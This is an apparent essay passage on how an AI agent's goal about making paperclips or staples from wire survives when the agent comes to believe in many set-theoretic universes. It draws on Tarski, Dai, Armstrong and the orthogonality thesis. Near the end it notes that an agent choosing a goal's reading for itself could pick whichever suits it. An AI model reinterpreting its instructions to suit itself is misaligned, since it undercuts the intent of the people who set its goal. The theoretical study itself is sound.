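If there were only one universe, the three readings would coincide, because that universe would be all the universes there are, have all the weight and be its own core. The agent's old goal covered only that case. All three readings agree with the old goal there, so examining it more closely won't help the agent choose between them. Similarly, in a corridor with four positions, "the right-hand end" and "three steps from the left" are the same place, and an agent has no reason to ask which one it wants until the corridor turns out to be longer.

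People cope with changes like this, though perhaps without solving the problem. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggests in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) that we mostly keep our old picture of the world and our old values, and add rules for when to consult the new physics. Similarly, the agent could go on treating CH as true or false when it decides what to make, and use the multiverse only when it talks to set theorists. Its goal would keep its old meaning, but the agent would be using its wire according to a picture of mathematics that it thinks is wrong.

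### Tarski's theorem

A goal might also fail to survive because the agent's language cannot express it. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences if those sentences have definite truth values and the language can describe elementary arithmetic. Arithmetic lets the language refer to its own sentences by code numbers.

Suppose a formula T(x) held of exactly the numbers that code true sentences. We could then use the method from Gödel's incompleteness theorems to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "T does not hold of the code number of L". If L is true, then T holds of its code number, so L is false. If L is false, then T does not hold of its code number, so L is true. Both cases are contradictory, so no such formula exists. Adding axioms does not help, because the theorem concerns what the language can define, not what anyone can prove.

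This result does not apply to the wire goal, because that goal concerns only one sentence. We can state its condition without the word "true" by writing "the score is the number of paperclips if every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the set of all real numbers", and the rest in the same way. The same method works for any finite list of sentences. A goal can even cover all statements about whole numbers, or all statements about sets of real numbers, because each of these classes concerns a fixed part of the universe of sets, and set theory can define truth within a fixed part.

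Some goals about set theory cannot be stated in the language of set theory. Suppose there is a single universe of sets, and the agent receives one unit of wire a day forever. On day n it should make a paperclip if the nth sentence of set theory is true and a staple if it is false. A formula that picked out the paperclip days would define truth for set theory, and by Tarski's theorem no formula of set theory can do that. We could state the goal by adding a truth predicate to the language. But the enlarged language cannot define its own truth either, so it could not express the corresponding goal about all of its own sentences.

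A condition that an agent can write down may still have no truth value. An agent that believes in many set-theoretic universes can write out CH as easily as one that believes in a single universe.

### Preferences over all of mathematics

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai proposed what people later called updateless decision theory. An agent using this theory treats its choice as the output of a program and works out what would logically follow from each possible output. The physical world might be a mathematical object that contains the program. Dai therefore suggested that the agent could have preferences over all mathematical structures, perhaps expressed as a utility function on conjunctions of sentences of set theory. He added that we might care about some structures directly, whether or not they exist physically.

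The wire goal, for example, assigns 1,000 to "CH, and the agent makes 1,000 paperclips" and 0 to "not CH, and the agent makes 1,000 paperclips". The agent controls only the second half of each conjunction. If the condition were about a digit of π, one of these conjunctions would contradict ZFC, and the agent would have assigned a value to something impossible. Since CH is independent of ZFC, the agent will never have to rule out either conjunction.

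Dai later worried that no formal theory would be enough for this purpose. Each part of mathematics he cares about can perhaps be expressed in some theory, but he argued that no single theory can express them all, because of Tarski's theorem. A utility function written in one theory would therefore leave out something he values.

The worry seems justified about writing down the whole goal, but less serious for acting on it. On day n, the agent with a daily unit of wire can write out the nth sentence, estimate how likely it is to be true and choose a product, without ever defining its total score. It cannot state within set theory how well it has done overall, so its designers could not prove there that its policy was good. Similarly, a person who cares about ever richer languages can express each concern when she comes to it, but not all of them in advance.

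In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), Dai raised a related problem about belief. Solomonoff induction is an idealised way of forming beliefs that gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. If the descriptions are all written in one formal language, none of them can describe a device that correctly reports which sentences of that language are true. An agent using this method would then give probability zero to an alien's claim to own such a device, whereas we would give it a small chance.

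In the comments, a reader asked whether "0 if the continuum hypothesis (CH) is true, otherwise 1" describes 0 or 1. The reply was that CH has a definite truth value in the standard interpretation of second-order ZFC, so the phrase describes a definite number, and not knowing which is ordinary mathematical uncertainty. Someone who believes in a single universe of sets would give the same answer about the wire, but our agent no longer holds that belief.

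Another proposal would prevent the goal from depending on CH at all. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015) represents every possible universe as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and gives more weight to sequences that short programs generate. In its main example, an agent values gliders, small moving patterns in a simulation called the Game of Life. So that the agent can look for gliders in any universe, its utility function decodes each sequence as a history of the game and rewards gliders where the cells obey the game's rules. A similar function could count paperclips. It could not depend on whether CH is true, because the essay treats only computable objects as fundamentally real and the rest as imaginary structures that we produce by manipulating symbols.

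Dai objected that many mathematicians seem to think they are studying something real, and that an AI with this assumption built in might be unable to reject it through reasoning if it were wrong. That is a good reason for caution. But an agent that makes no assumptions about which mathematical objects exist cannot have a settled goal about them, so the designer has to choose between a goal about objects that might not exist and a goal that might leave out objects that do.

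### The orthogonality thesis

If learning more mathematics can undermine a goal, perhaps very intelligent agents cannot have that goal. This would be relevant to the orthogonality thesis from Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limits, in principle, on its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent might want to prove the Gödel sentence of the being it would become if it were more intelligent, and this goal changes whenever the agent's intelligence changes. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He allows impossible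 goals, such as disproving *modus ponens*, the rule that derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B", within classical logic. An agent with this goal would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, a task that is perfectly clear but hopeless.

The wire goal is simple and doesn't mention intelligence, so it seems to fall under the narrower thesis. One could argue that it is a counterexample, because an agent must believe in one universe of sets to have the goal in its original form. If that belief is a mistake, and sufficiently intelligent agents always discover the mistake, then none of them will have the goal for long. Both conditions are doubtful. Gödel was highly intelligent and believed in one universe, and Armstrong argues that if we can build AI at all, we could build one with any goal a human has had. Gödel wanted to know whether CH was true, though he isn't known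 to have had the wire goal. The narrower thesis also claims only that such agents can exist, not that they would keep their goals whatever they learned.

One of Armstrong's arguments does not cover CH. He points out that we can pair any *measurable* goal with a reward signal, and that an ideal reward-maximising agent would then pursue it, but nobody can build a device that gives a reward when CH is true. An agent with a fixed utility of 0.6 per paperclip and 0.4 per staple could easily have any level of intelligence, but it would just like paperclips more than staples. To have a goal about CH, it would have to be willing to change these figures if it learned something about CH.

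This suggests an argument that the wire goal has no content once the agent believes in many universes. Such an agent may already know how CH behaves in each kind of universe, so nothing it could still learn would show that making paperclips is right. Someone who wants to disprove *modus ponens* can at least describe what success would look like, but here nothing would count as success. The instruction would be as meaningless as "make paperclips if it is five o'clock on the sun". The case would then not count against the orthogonality thesis, which is about goals, because the agent would have only a sentence that resembles a goal.

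I think this goes too far, because the instruction is incomplete rather than meaningless. It determines what to make in any particular universe, and the agent can still tell that splitting the wire evenly is better than wasting it, whichever universe we consider.

After the crisis, then, the goal's content seems to depend on a further choice of a universe, a set of weights or a rule such as "in the core". Once someone has made that choice, the orthogonality thesis applies to the completed goal as it does to any other. Greater intelligence would help the agent work out the consequences of each choice, and perhaps guess which one the person who gave the instruction would have made, but it would not by itself make any of them correct. The weakness of this account is that it does not specify who may choose, and an agent that chooses for itself can pick whichever reading suits the nearer machine.

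De Blanc's paper suggests a partial remedy. He imagines programmers defining the agent's utility function over a whole family of possible ontologies before they switch the agent on. For the wire, this might take one extra line telling the agent to go by the core if there turn out to be many universes of sets. But set theorists have had to assume an extendible cardinal to prove that a core exists, so the programmers should probably add a second line for the case in which there isn't one.
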